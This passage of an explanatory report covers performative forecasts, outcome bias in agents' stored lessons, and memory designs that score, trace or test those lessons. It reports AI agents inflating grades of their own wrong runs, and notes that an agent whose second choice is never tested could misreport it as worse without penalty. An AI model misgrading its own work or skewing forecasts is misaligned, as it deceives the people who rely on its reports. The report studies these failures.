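However, more than one forecast may be accurate. In another example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a bank, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Given the reader response assumed in the example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would all turn out accurate. Refitting would move the forecast to 10% if it started below 60%, and to 90% if it started above. Both figures have an expected Brier score of 0.09, so the log would look equally good whether the forecast had calmed depositors or helped to ruin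 the bank. More generally, Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find accurate predictions of social events efficiently, however the predictions influence the data, and shows that such predictions are often undesirable.

### How far the theory has got

Kehrenberg and colleagues explain why researchers know more about stable forecasts than about best-scoring ones. An agent can check whether a forecast of 60% is stable just by announcing it and observing what happens, but to check whether it has the best score, the agent has to know how the world would respond to every other possible forecast.

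*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) divides the response into a part that doesn't depend on the model and a feedback part that does, and proves that two rounds of refitting are enough to separate them. For supplier A, the agent's figures went from 80% to 70% to 65%. They moved by 10 points and then by 5, so the feedback part is 5/10 = 0.5 times the announcement. The independent part is 0.70 − 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.30, and the stable point is 0.30/(1 − 0.5) = 0.60. The agent could therefore announce 60% without waiting for the remaining rounds.

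Hardt also considers feedback so strong that ordinary refitting would never converge. In that case, a large enough penalty on big predictions makes the process converge to a multiple of the independent part. These results describe averages over unlimited data, but a buyer with ten trucks sees only ten deliveries a round. With so few, chance alone typically moves the observed rate by about 15 points, which would hide movements of 10 and 5 points. The calculation also requires the response to stay the same between rounds. Hardt's analysis of changing conditions implies that if a port closes between rounds, the ratio no longer measures feedback.

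Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study learning from limited data and find a trade-off between changing the world and learning from it. They apply their results to German employment records, where a forecast that someone will stay unemployed can lead to a place in job training, which may then make the forecast wrong. In the worst case they consider, a model's predictions come true in the sample it learns from but turn out false in the wider population. A company that tested its purchasing agent on a few cooperative customers could face this problem when it released the agent to everyone.

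None of these comparisons includes the option of giving no advice. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) notes that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues compares deployed models with one another but not with having no model, so it can't be used to define the effect of deploying one. A buyer deciding whether to pay for an agent needs to compare outcomes with and without it.

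### Accuracy that rises while the predictor stays the same

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) measured how people's reactions can improve a predictor's record. Participants chose between taking two boxes and taking only the second. The first always held $1. The second held $3 if an "AI system" had predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were fixed before people chose, so taking both boxes always paid $1 more.

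In the relevant version, 201 people played five rounds and saw the prediction after each. The supposed AI always predicted "only the second box" for one group and "both boxes" for the other, without any algorithm generating these predictions. Across the two groups, the accuracy of the predictions still rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

The rise came from the group for which the prediction was always "both boxes". The second box was always empty for this group, so members who took only that box earned nothing and had good reason to take both next time. By the last round, 30.6% still took only the second box, so the fixed prediction was right about the other 69.4%. Someone who plotted the accuracy over time could have concluded that the system was learning about its users, although its prediction never changed. People changed their choices partly because they were learning from losses that the prediction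 itself caused, but much real advice also affects payoffs.

A predictor can also physically cause the outcome it predicts. *The Two Settings of Kind and Wicked Learning Environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) calls an environment wicked when the information people learn from doesn't match the situation in which they apply it. The paper retells the story of a physician who felt his patients' tongues and then forecast typhoid. His forecasts were always right, and would have scored very well in a recommendation log, because his hands were spreading the disease.

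### Medical predictions that harm patients and still pass validation

Better hygiene could fix the physician's error, but a hospital can do harm even when it follows a sound statistical model. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2025) describes a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from the growth rate of the tumor, and it reserves treatment for patients with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumors lose the treatment because those tumors kill sooner. But fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiation, so the hospital now withholds treatment from the patients whom radiation would have helped.

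A made-up example shows why the usual check misses this. Suppose 100 patients have slow-growing tumors and 100 have fast-growing ones. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60 of the slow-growing group and 40 of the fast-growing group survived six months. After the change, the slow-growing group still had 60 survivors, but the fast-growing group had only 25. Fifteen more patients died within six months, yet the model separated survivors from non-survivors better than before. The standard measure of this, the AUC, rose from 0.60 to 0.68. The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random survivor above a random non-survivor, with ties counted as half.

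A calibration check would show a discrepancy, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients of whom only 25% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both on the historical data and after doctors start using it either changed no treatment or changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. A forecast should therefore lose calibration when people act on it and their actions affect the outcome.

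The loss doesn't show whether the effect was good or bad. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, contrasts models that predict death with models that predict readmission to hospital. A prediction of death can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving care, and the patient's death then makes the prediction correct. A prediction of readmission can lead the hospital to arrange follow-up care that keeps the patient well, so the prediction turns out wrong because it was useful. Similarly, a purchasing agent may warn of a late delivery, which prompts the buyer to phone the supplier, and then log a false alarm because the delivery arrives on time. If the agent warns less often as a result, the buyer stops phoning.

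Routine refitting makes the radiotherapy case worse. Refitted on the new data, the hospital's model would predict 25% for fast-growing tumors. It would be calibrated again but would still steer treatment away from those patients, and further refitting would not change its predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues add that American and European guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance, whereas they recommend monitoring treatment decisions and patients' outcomes.

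### Comparison groups

The easiest way to get counterfactual evidence is to use a comparison that already exists. The simplest is between results before and after the agent was introduced, but van Amsterdam and colleagues warn that other policies and general trends change over the same period. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on the fact that people handling similar cases often decide them differently. If one purchasing manager takes the agent's recommendation of A while a colleague with similar orders chooses B, their combined records include deliveries from both.

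*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) uses such differences in a test called contraction. The test starts with the cases approved by the most lenient decision-maker, whose approvals produced the most results. The algorithm rejects some of these cases until it is as strict as another decision-maker, and the researcher compares the two failure rates. This works even when people base their decisions on unrecorded information, but the decision-makers must receive similar cases. If the colleague who prefers B also gets all the urgent orders, the comparison will partly measure urgency.

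*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes that where experts consistently reject a type of case, the algorithm should use their judgment in place of the missing outcome. That is sensible if the experts are right, but a model trained this way on the Houston admissions might have learned to predict that the 50 rejected applicants would fail.

The strongest evidence comes from assigning advice at random. Van Amsterdam and colleagues favor a cluster trial, in which a random selection of caregivers gets access to the model and the others don't. A manufacturer could do the same with its purchasing departments. The difference in average results would measure the effect of having access to the agent, including any changes in how the staff behave. But the trial needs many departments, and some must go without the agent throughout.

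### Sending a few orders elsewhere

A company with only one department can randomize individual orders. Suppose the agent handles 100 orders, sends 90 to A and sends 10, chosen at random, to B. To estimate how B would have done with all 100, it can use inverse-probability weighting, in which each observed result counts for more the less likely it was to be observed:

$$\hat{r}_B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\mathbf{1}[S_i = B]\;Y_i}{e_i}$$

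Here $n$ is the number of orders, $S_i$ is the supplier that received order $i$, $Y_i$ is 1 if the delivery was on time and 0 if not, and $e_i$ is the probability that the agent would send order $i$ to B. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[S_i = B]$ is 1 for B's orders and 0 for the rest. With $n = 100$ and $e_i = 0.1$, each of B's deliveries counts as ten orders, so if 7 of B's 10 deliveries arrive on time, the estimate is $(7/0.1)/100 = 0.70$.

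With equal probabilities, the formula gives the same answer as dividing 7 by 10. It becomes useful when the agent tries B more often on some kinds of order than on others. Suppose it sends B 20 of 100 routine orders, of which 18 arrive on time, and 5 of 100 urgent orders, of which 2 do. The plain average is 20/25, or 80%, but it mostly reflects routine orders. The weighted estimate is $(18/0.2 + 2/0.05)/200 = 0.65$, which is the right average of 90% and 40% for a buyer with equal numbers of both. However, each urgent delivery counts as twenty, so one more arriving on time by chance would raise the estimate by 10 points.

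The same weights would correct the bias in the complaints described earlier. Buyers report back with probability 0.5 if their order was late and 0.05 if it was on time. Dividing the ten reports of late orders by 0.5 and the four reports of on-time orders by 0.05 gives 20 late and 80 on-time orders, which restores the true on-time rate of 80%. An agent rarely knows how likely people are to report back. When it randomizes orders itself, however, it knows the probabilities exactly, provided the log records them at the time.

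For non-randomized decisions, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains precise estimates only under two conditions. Among cases with the same recorded features, whether a result is observed must not depend on what the result would be. Every kind of case must also have a real chance of being observed. A manager who privately sends the difficult orders to A violates the first condition. A rule that urgent orders never go to B violates the second, and then no weighting can estimate how B's urgent deliveries would turn out.

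If B is really 10 points worse than A, randomly assigning ten orders to B will cause one extra late delivery on average. The result is also imprecise, since 7 out of 10 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. It also applies only to B's present workload. If the agent then moved all 100 orders to B, the supplier might fall behind, much as the recommended road fills with cars. Splitting orders also can't show how the agent's published figure affects A, because every buyer sees the same figure. To learn that, the company would have to vary the figure or who sees it.

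Randomizing the buyer's choice can also encourage the agent to be honest. If the buyer always takes the agent's first choice, the forecast for the second choice, supplier B, is never tested, and the agent could make B look worse than it is without hurting its score. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a 2014 proposal by Chen and others that decision-makers randomize for this reason, so that every forecast has some chance of being tested.

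### When chance should not decide the advice

Randomly sending a routine order of bolts to supplier B does little harm, and the buyer can agree to it beforehand. Random assignment becomes unacceptable when the agent already has good reason to think one option is worse and the person could lose something serious. Medical researchers require equipoise, which means that experts must be genuinely uncertain which treatment is better before researchers assign patients at random. A doctor who knew that fast-growing tumors respond to radiation couldn't ethically withhold it from a random tenth of patients with such tumors to improve a model. Limiting the experiment to a small share of people doesn't change this, and for an agent with a million users, even one percent is ten thousand people.

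It is wrong for an agent to pick a recommendation at random without saying so, even when the options are close. Someone who asks which supplier, medicine or lawyer to choose will assume the answer is the agent's best judgment, so a random pick misleads them. Even a buyer who agrees to a random pick can't consent for others. If the agent is choosing a supplier of aircraft brake parts, the passengers bear the risk of the experiment without being asked.

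Random assignment is easier to defend when there isn't enough of something for everyone. A job center with fifty training places and two hundred equally suitable applicants has to turn people away, and a lottery is arguably the fairest and most informative way to choose among them. A company that can't introduce an agent everywhere at once can likewise draw lots to decide which departments get it first. When neither random assignment nor a natural comparison like the one in Houston is available, the agent should record B's result as unknown, even if it logged a forecast for B when it gave the advice.

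## How agents turn outcomes into stored lessons

Knowing how a recommendation turned out helps an agent later only if that knowledge carries over into its next sessions. In most current systems, it carries over as a lesson, a general rule that the agent writes into its memory and rereads in those sessions.

### From a finished run to a stored lesson

The cycle begins when a run, one attempt at a task, ends. The system keeps a transcript of what the agent read, did and observed. On a benchmark, a program usually then labels the run a success or a failure by checking the answer or the final state of a simulated world. In ordinary use there is often no such program, so a language model labels the run, and it may be the same model that did the task.

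Next, a model reads the transcript and the label and writes a lesson. After a late delivery from supplier A, the purchasing agent might write that buyers should check a supplier's delivery record before comparing prices, that supplier A is unreliable, or that reviews are worthless. The label isn't enough to determine which of these is right, because it rates only the run as a whole. The system stores the lesson, sometimes with a score for how useful it seems. When a similar task arrives, the system searches for the lesson and adds it to the new session's prompt, usually without the transcript, so the agent sees the rule but not the late delivery that led to it.

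Shinn and colleagues introduced an early version of this cycle, Reflexion, in 2023. An agent that failed a task wrote a short reflection on the failure and read it before trying the same task again, so a bad reflection was soon tested. *ReasoningBank* (2025), by Ouyang and colleagues, draws lessons from successes as well as failures and looks for strategies that carry over to other tasks. In its experiments, agents performed consistently better and did less redundant exploration. But when a lesson is applied to a different task, an error in it may go unnoticed for a long time.

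Later tests of the method gave mixed results. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, adapted it to eight sets of tasks, including simulated housework, science experiments and online shopping requests. It raised the average score from 79.5 to 81.7, but on four of the eight sets the agent did slightly worse than it did without memory. Even accurate lessons can have side effects, such as making an agent behave less safely.

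### Outcome bias and lessons from bad luck

In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey described outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out rather than by what was known when it was made. Suppose supplier A's first truck is late. The earlier calculation showed that A was still the better choice at that point, but someone with outcome bias would call ordering from A a mistake. An agent that writes "avoid supplier A" into its memory after one late truck has overreacted, and it will treat that note as a lesson from experience in later sessions.

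*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tested whether language models do this, using 256 synthetic worlds. Each world had a recurring task, such as exporting data or sending invoices, and two tools that could perform it. The tools cost the same and differed only in reliability. A log covered the last 180 to 365 runs of each tool, in which the better one had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. In a sample world, the better tool had succeeded in 202 of 240 runs and the worse one in 145 of 240. One more failure would lower the better tool's rate from 84.2% to 83.8%, which is no reason to switch. This was true in every world, because Nakayashiki kept only those in which the better tool would stay well ahead after any one further result.

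In each world, a scripted run used one of the tools and then succeeded or failed, as assigned in advance. Eleven models read these runs and wrote lessons using slightly modified instructions from *ReasoningBank*. A fresh session of the same model then received the log, the result of the previous run and one note from memory, and named the tool it would call first next time. The note was the lesson from that run, the lesson from a run with the opposite result, an irrelevant fact, or a bare order to use the worse tool. Nakayashiki published the plan before collecting the 90,084 answers, all on October 9, 2026.

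After a chance failure of the better tool, models that read the lesson from that failure chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time. The rate was 0.4% for models that saw the same log and failure report but read the irrelevant note instead, and also 0.4% for models that read a lesson from a success. When the previous run had succeeded, models that read the failure lesson chose the worse tool only 0.2% of the time, so the models were misled only when they had both the lesson and a recent failure.

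Lucky successes did much less damage. When the worse tool happened to succeed, the models chose it next time in 0.4% of cases with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. One possible reason, which Nakayashiki suggests but did not test separately, is that *ReasoningBank* has different instructions for successes and failures. After a failure, the model has to work out why the run failed and how to prevent it. This presupposes that the agent did something wrong, so the model will look for a mistake even when it has just read about a random server error.

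The size of the lesson's effect also depended on whether the log included a statement that failures were independent one-off events, as it did in half of the worlds. Nakayashiki measured the effect by taking the difference in worse-tool choices between a reported failure and a reported success, then subtracting the same difference for readers of the irrelevant note. The effect was 4.2 percentage points with the statement and 18.1 points without it. Without the statement, a model could reasonably treat the better tool as possibly broken, so switching wasn't a clear error, although the lesson contained no new evidence of a breakdown. The 4.2-point figure is therefore the safer estimate of clear errors.

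The lesson had little effect on five of the 11 models. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool after a chance failure, with or without the lesson. With the lesson, Claude Haiku 5.5 chose it in 5% of cases and GPT-6 Luna in 3%. The table shows the rates for the other six models and the results of two attempts to reword the instructions.

| Model | Lesson, original instructions | Lesson, decision-quality note added | Lesson, one neutral instruction | Irrelevant note |
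|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 39.1% | 33.1% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 27.7% | 16.0% | 3.1% | 0.0% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.9% | 18.4% | 15.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.5% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 12.5% | 10.5% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 10.5% | 2.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| All 11 models | 11.6% | 7.5% | 3.1% | 0.4% |

The first rewording added three sentences instructing the writer to judge whether the decision was sound given what was known beforehand, not to treat a single outcome as evidence either way, and to recommend a change only if the decision had been unsound. This cut the overall rate to 7.5%. The second used one neutral instruction after both successes and failures and included an invitation to say so if nothing needed to change. The rate fell to 3.1%, though it isn't clear which change caused the drop. Neither rewording helped Mistral Large 4 much.

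A harmless-looking rule can mislead, as the example lessons show. In one world, Qwen 3.8 Max wrote that if the first backup tool fails, the agent should try the other one in the same run. This is sensible advice for recovering from an error, but in the next session the agent applied it to a new run, where nothing had failed yet, and started with the worse tool. In another world, by contrast, Claude Opus 5.5 wrote that one failure was "expected variance (roughly 1 in 8 runs)" and advised keeping the same tool.

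A developer would have trouble catching the bad lessons with a simple filter. Grok 4.7's failure lessons misled it without ever naming the worse tool, while two-thirds of Claude Opus 5.5's named it and did no harm. Testing the models with planted orders wouldn't have worked either. Kimi K3 never obeyed the bare order to use the worse tool, and Grok 4.7 obeyed it in only 4 of 1,024 answers, but both followed lessons they had written themselves.

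The experiment covers only synthetic tasks and one lesson read once. It can't show what happens when an agent accumulates hundreds of lessons, which might correct one another or compound the error. The models named a tool without running it, and they could see the full log, which a real agent often can't. Nakayashiki also didn't include a note that only restated the failure, so part of the effect may come from reading about it twice. The rewordings might also stop an agent from learning that a tool had broken, which would be no better than overreacting to a single failure. Nobody knows whether they would, because no failure in the experiment was a sign of real trouble.

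### When the agent marks its own work

In that experiment the labels were at least true, since the failed runs really had failed. When a model does the labeling, the label itself may be wrong. Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, study memories in which each past run carries a score that the agent, or a closely related model, has assigned. They define the bias of a score as

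$$b_i = r_i - U_i$$

where $r_i$ is the grade given to run $i$ and $U_i$ is its true usefulness. Two things make this bias dangerous. Wrong runs get grades that are too high on average, and the most overrated of the wrong runs are also the ones with the most influence on later decisions. The agent therefore reuses the mistakes it was most confident about.

An agent that scores its wrong runs too highly can retrieve them much more often. Suppose a memory holds 80 correct runs, each scored 1, and 20 wrong runs that should score 0. The agent retrieves run $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q_i/T}$, where $Q_i$ is the stored score and $T$ controls how strongly retrieval favors high scores. With $T = 0.5$ and correct scores, wrong runs make up about 3% of retrievals. If the agent grades the wrong runs at 0.8, their share rises to 14%. Ignoring scores during retrieval removes this effect.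 But Asadolahi and colleagues show that if the score appears beside the memory, an agent that trusts high scores more will still give wrong runs too much weight.

Asadolahi and colleagues found that more capable models graded more accurately as judges, but their errors still correlated with the bias in the original grades. A second judge with the same biases will approve the same plausible mistakes. They prove that a check can correct the scores only if its errors are sufficiently independent of the agent's, and they suggest running the code or looking up the facts instead of asking another model to grade the work.

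They tested a correction of this kind, which needs no answer key, on BIRD, a benchmark for turning questions into database queries. An agent without memory got 52.4% right, one with self-graded memory 54.0%, and one with corrected scores 56.9%. In this test, the inflated scores reduced the benefit of memory but did not eliminate it.

One of the better arguments for following up on advice is that outcomes can be recorded independently of the agent's judgment. A warehouse's receiving record shows when a truck arrived, and the agent's blind spots don't affect it. Outcomes are noisy, but the noise averages out over enough deliveries, while collecting more self-grades doesn't remove their bias.

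### Counting the evidence behind a lesson

Several newer designs try to avoid turning one result directly into a rule. The simplest way is to record how much evidence supports each lesson. Some systems rate a lesson by its success rate alone. *Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this treats one lucky success in one attempt like a proven record of 97 in 100. Its system, BEAM, represents each lesson's usefulness with a beta distribution, as in the earlier estimate for supplier A, and starts from Beta(1,1), which stands for no evidence.

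If BEAM simply counted results, a lesson with one success in one trial would get Beta(2,1), with a mean of 0.67, and a lesson with 97 successes in 100 trials would get Beta(98,4), with a mean of 0.96. The well-tested lesson has the higher mean, although its raw success rate is lower. BEAM then draws a random value from each distribution and uses the lessons with the highest draws. In this example, the lesson with one trial would draw the higher value about 8% of the time, so it would still be tried occasionally.

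The actual system is more elaborate, because a lesson can be useful for one task and harmful for another. A small trained model takes the current task and the lesson as input and estimates the two numbers of the distribution. This makes the agent harder to inspect. People can read the lessons, but when the agent trusts them depends partly on the extra model's weights, which people can't edit the way they would edit a note.

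An agent usually reads several lessons at once, so BEAM also has to work out which ones helped. After each task, it removes one lesson at a time and runs the task again. It counts a lesson as helpful if removing it turns a success into a failure, and as harmful if removing it turns a failure into a success. On five benchmarks of exam questions and programming, BEAM averaged 53.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, against 49.5% for the best competing memory method and 48.2% without memory. BEAM makes several attempts at each task when it writes lessons, which may explain part of its lead.

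Rerunning works for exam questions because the answer key stays the same. A purchasing agent can rerun a decision to find out whether it would have recommended supplier B without a certain lesson, but not whether B would have delivered on time. BEAM's method of assigning credit needs such counterfactual outcomes, which a buyer's records lack. The agent could still adopt BEAM's way of counting evidence, which doesn't need them.

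### Passing credit back to earlier lessons

Agents often derive new lessons from earlier ones. Suppose an agent learns to distrust delivery promises, then uses that rule on an order and writes a second lesson about asking for delivery records. If the second lesson later helps with a hundred orders, the first should get some of the credit, but a system that scores only the lessons used on each order would give it none.

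Liao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *MemQ*, solve this by keeping each memory's provenance, the record of which evidence and which earlier conclusions a stored item came from. When the agent creates a memory, MemQ links it to the memories that the agent had retrieved for that task. A later result then travels back along the links. Leaving out some averaging and a cap on the size of each change, the update is

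$$Q(m) \leftarrow Q(m) + \alpha\,(\gamma\lambda)^{d}\,\delta$$

$Q(m)$ is the estimated value of memory $m$, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $d$ is the number of links between $m$ and the memory that the agent used. The error $\delta$ is the new result plus the discounted estimated value of the newly created memory, minus the used memory's old value. The factors $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ make the update smaller as $d$ grows. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $\lambda = 0.5$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and an error of −0.4, the value of the used memory falls by 0.20, the value of the memory it came from falls by 0.09, and the value of the one before that falls by 0.04.

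On five benchmarks of programming, data analysis and other work with tools, MemQ solved an average of 56.2% of new tasks, compared with 53.7% for the best competing method and 48.5% without memory. When Liao and colleagues let credit reach only the memories in use, the success rate on new tasks fell by 4 to 9 points on the three benchmarks they tested, which suggests that the links between memories contribute. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, MemQ led the best competing method by less than one point, perhaps because a self-contained question offers little chance to reuse a procedure.

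A link in MemQ shows only that the agent had retrieved a memory, so a lesson that happened to be in the prompt gets the same share of credit as the one that determined the decision. The update also lowers the value of lessons because of bad luck. If a closed port makes one delivery late, the lesson behind the order loses value, and so do the lessons it came from, although none of them concerned the port. The effects of luck should average out over many results, but a buyer who orders monthly won't have many.

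### Keeping lessons on trial

Another approach is to treat each lesson as a hypothesis and test its predictions before trusting it. Statisticians call this prequential testing, from "predictive" and "sequential", because each forecast is made before the result is known and then scored against it. *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to agents in a system called StepLearn.

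After an informative step, such as an error message, a small model writes a lesson that states when it applies, what to do, what the agent should then observe, and which observations would count for or against it. The agent can use the lesson right away, but only until the current run ends. The system also tests a second copy, which is hidden from the agent. Whenever the agent later does something that fits the lesson, the system freezes the lesson's prediction before the action takes place and then compares it with what happened. The comparison uses fixed rules, so no model evaluates its own lesson. The run that produced the lesson doesn't count toward the test, and each later run counts at most once.

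The lesson becomes available to future runs when

$$n^+ \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{n^+}{n} \ge 0.67$$

where $n$ is the number of later runs that gave a clear verdict and $n^+$ is the number that supported the lesson. Two confirmations out of two are enough. After one contradiction the lesson needs three confirmations, since two out of three falls just short of 0.67. This is a low bar. If the predicted event happened half the time whatever the agent did, a worthless lesson would pass its first two tests one time in four.

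StepLearn therefore keeps monitoring lessons after it promotes them and withdraws those that turn out badly. On ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks, the agent succeeded in 84.0% of runs with GPT-5-mini, compared with 71.3% for the strongest rival method. When Zhao and colleagues switched off the later checks, success dropped to 76.4%. Most of the decline came late, with a fall from 81.3% in the fourth round to 67.9% in the fifth, so a memory can evidently work well for some time before bad lessons reduce its success rate. The main experiments all kept the trial period before promotion, so they don't show how much it contributes to StepLearn's lead.

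A correct prediction also doesn't prove that following the lesson helps. "Suppliers whose reviews mention missed dates will deliver late" could pass every test even if the alternative suppliers were worse. Zhao and colleagues leave the causal question to future work. Still, a trial would have prevented the purchasing agent's first overreaction, because "A's next deliveries will be late" would have had to come true at least twice before the rule could influence another buyer. With monthly orders, the trial would last at least two months.

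### When no news is not good news

All three of these methods depend on a result, but often the agent gets one only if it acts, and gets it late. Researchers call this kind of decision apple tasting, because a shopper learns whether an apple is good only by buying it. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies it in agents that decide which facts about a user to keep. If the agent discards a fact, it never learns whether the fact would have been useful. A fact that it keeps but hasn't needed after a month may be useless, or may be needed later.

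The method waits for a fixed period and counts a fact as useful if the agent has retrieved and used it by then. It then corrects for facts that would have proved useful later. Suppose 80% of useful facts are used within the period, and the agent has used 40% of the facts of some type. The best estimate of the share that are useful is 0.4/0.8, or 50%. The method also leans toward keeping types of fact it has rarely kept, because it can learn about them only by keeping some. It starts from a rule fitted to other users and adjusts that rule to the current user.

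The gains were modest. In a test with long histories and room for 1,000 facts, when a fact would have helped, the agent still had it 76.5% of the time, compared with 73.8% when it stored everything and dropped the oldest facts. With room for only 120 facts, the figures were 25.2% and 20.2%.

Ji and colleagues' design differs from the others in counting a fact as useful if the agent later needed it for an answer, whether or not the answer helped anyone. A note that supplier A is dependable could score highly because the agent consulted it for every order, including the late ones. But the correction for delay would suit advice well. An agent that has heard nothing about a delivery for a week shouldn't record a success, and if it knows that 80% of complaints arrive within a month, it can estimate how many are still to come.

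### Keeping the evidence attached

Even a carefully scored lesson may be wrong, so it helps if a later session can look up where it came from. Lee and colleagues built a memory that allows this after studying how memory causes failures. They collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. A language model compared the transcripts and traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed. In 70 cases the item was wrong, in 41 it was right but didn't apply to the task, in 45 the agent misused it, and in 28 the agent overlooked a better one. The other 48% of failures had no visible link to memory and may have been ordinary variation between runs.

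One wrong rule was that a task involving a lamp was finished once the object stood beside the lit lamp. A model had derived the rule from a transcript that contradicted it, but the agent that followed the rule never saw that transcript.

WikiTrace links each lesson to a summary of why the original run succeeded or failed, and to the full transcript. The agent starts with all the lessons and is prompted to open the source when a lesson lacks detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run. It averaged 90.2 across the eight sets of tasks, compared with 87.0 for an agent with the same lessons but no sources and 79.5 for one without memory.

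Lee and colleagues also measured how often the agent, when given memory, failed tasks that it usually solved without it. It failed 6.5% of these tasks when it had only the lessons and 4.5% when it could check their sources. When run again without memory, it failed 9.7%, so both versions with memory did better than chance variation alone. The agent with sources had also been told to check them, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of access.

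On the two benchmarks where Lee and colleagues compared them, lessons from failed runs raised scores more than lessons from successful runs did. But without access to the sources, lessons from failed runs also broke the most tasks that had worked before, just over 9% on each benchmark. Access to the sources lowered this to 7.1% on one benchmark and 8.9% on the other. In the two-tool experiment, the harm also came from lessons about failures.

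When the agent opened a source, what it found changed its plan 43% of the time. Checking helped most when something had just gone wrong and the agent looked for a particular fact, such as the exact form of a command. It raised the cost per task by about 17%. The method will become harder to use as the memory grows, because every lesson goes into the prompt at the start.

An agent with access to the evidence may still weigh it badly. The models in the two-tool experiment had the complete log, and some still followed a lesson that it contradicted. A transcript of one unlucky run wouldn't have helped them, because it would only have confirmed that the tool failed. For the same reason, a note about supplier A should link to all ten deliveries and the notice of the port closure, as well as to the late truck that prompted it. Even then, correcting the note doesn't correct any production schedule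 the agent has already based on it.

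## Revising a conclusion and everything that rested on it

Suppose supplier A writes that its next shipment will arrive four days later than promised. The purchasing agent has to revise its expected delivery date, giving the message the weight it deserves. It also has to find and rework the plans it based on the old date. An agent can succeed at either task and fail at the other.

### Attachment to one's own earlier answer

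An agent that reviews its advice can usually see that advice. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured what difference this makes. A model first chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then read advice attributed to a second model, along with that model's stated accuracy, and gave a final answer. The researchers had invented the second model, so they could make it agree, disagree or stay silent, and set its stated accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. The first model could see its first answer in half of the trials and saw "xx" instead in the other half.

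The main model, Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when it couldn't see its first answer and in 13.1% when it could. It never changed a visible answer when the adviser gave no advice. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model. In an easier task, the researchers swapped the first answer for an obviously wrong one, and the model rejected it about three-quarters of the time, so simple copying doesn't explain why the model kept its own answers.

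Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. If a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, Bayes' rule puts its new confidence at

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7} = 0.63$$

so it should keep the answer. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, disagreement moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows, on average. A drop that large would take the model from 80% to about 37%, and it would switch. Agreement moved its confidence by roughly the right amount.

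Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o and o1-preview also tended to keep their earlier answer when it was visible. None of these models is current, and judging a city's latitude is much simpler than choosing a supplier. Still, the obvious remedy is easy to apply. A developer could give the delivery record to a new session without the old recommendation, or present the recommendation as someone else's. The best agent in FutureSim likewise picked the right answer more often when it started afresh than when it revised its own forecasts.

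An agent that reconsidered all its old advice afresh, though, would reverse some of it for no reason. The published averages imply that Gemma changed roughly 12% of its answers when it saw neither its first answer nor any advice. Those changes came from randomness in the model's output and small differences in the prompt.

### Ignoring contrary evidence, and dropping answers that still stand

Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will assume that Tweety flies, and should drop the assumption on hearing that Tweety is a penguin. In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) generate long conversations of this kind, with invented words in place of birds and penguins so that a model can't answer from general knowledge. They ask the model after each new fact whether the conclusion holds, then compare its accuracy on facts that support its current answer with its accuracy on facts that overturn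 it.

The study tested nine models, one of them in two modes, on two kinds of reasoning. In 17 of the 19 combinations of model and reasoning type that could be compared, the model handled supporting facts significantly better than defeating ones. The difference was most extreme for GPT-5.1. On rules with exceptions, it answered correctly after about 97% of the supporting facts and 3.5% of the defeating ones. Its gap was only about 25 points when the task was to follow a property down a hierarchy of categories.

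The models often identified the contrary evidence but didn't revise their answers. GPT-5-mini correctly labeled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the conclusion but revised its answer after only 20.3% of them. A purchasing agent with this fault could write in its log that the late deliveries count against supplier A and still recommend it.

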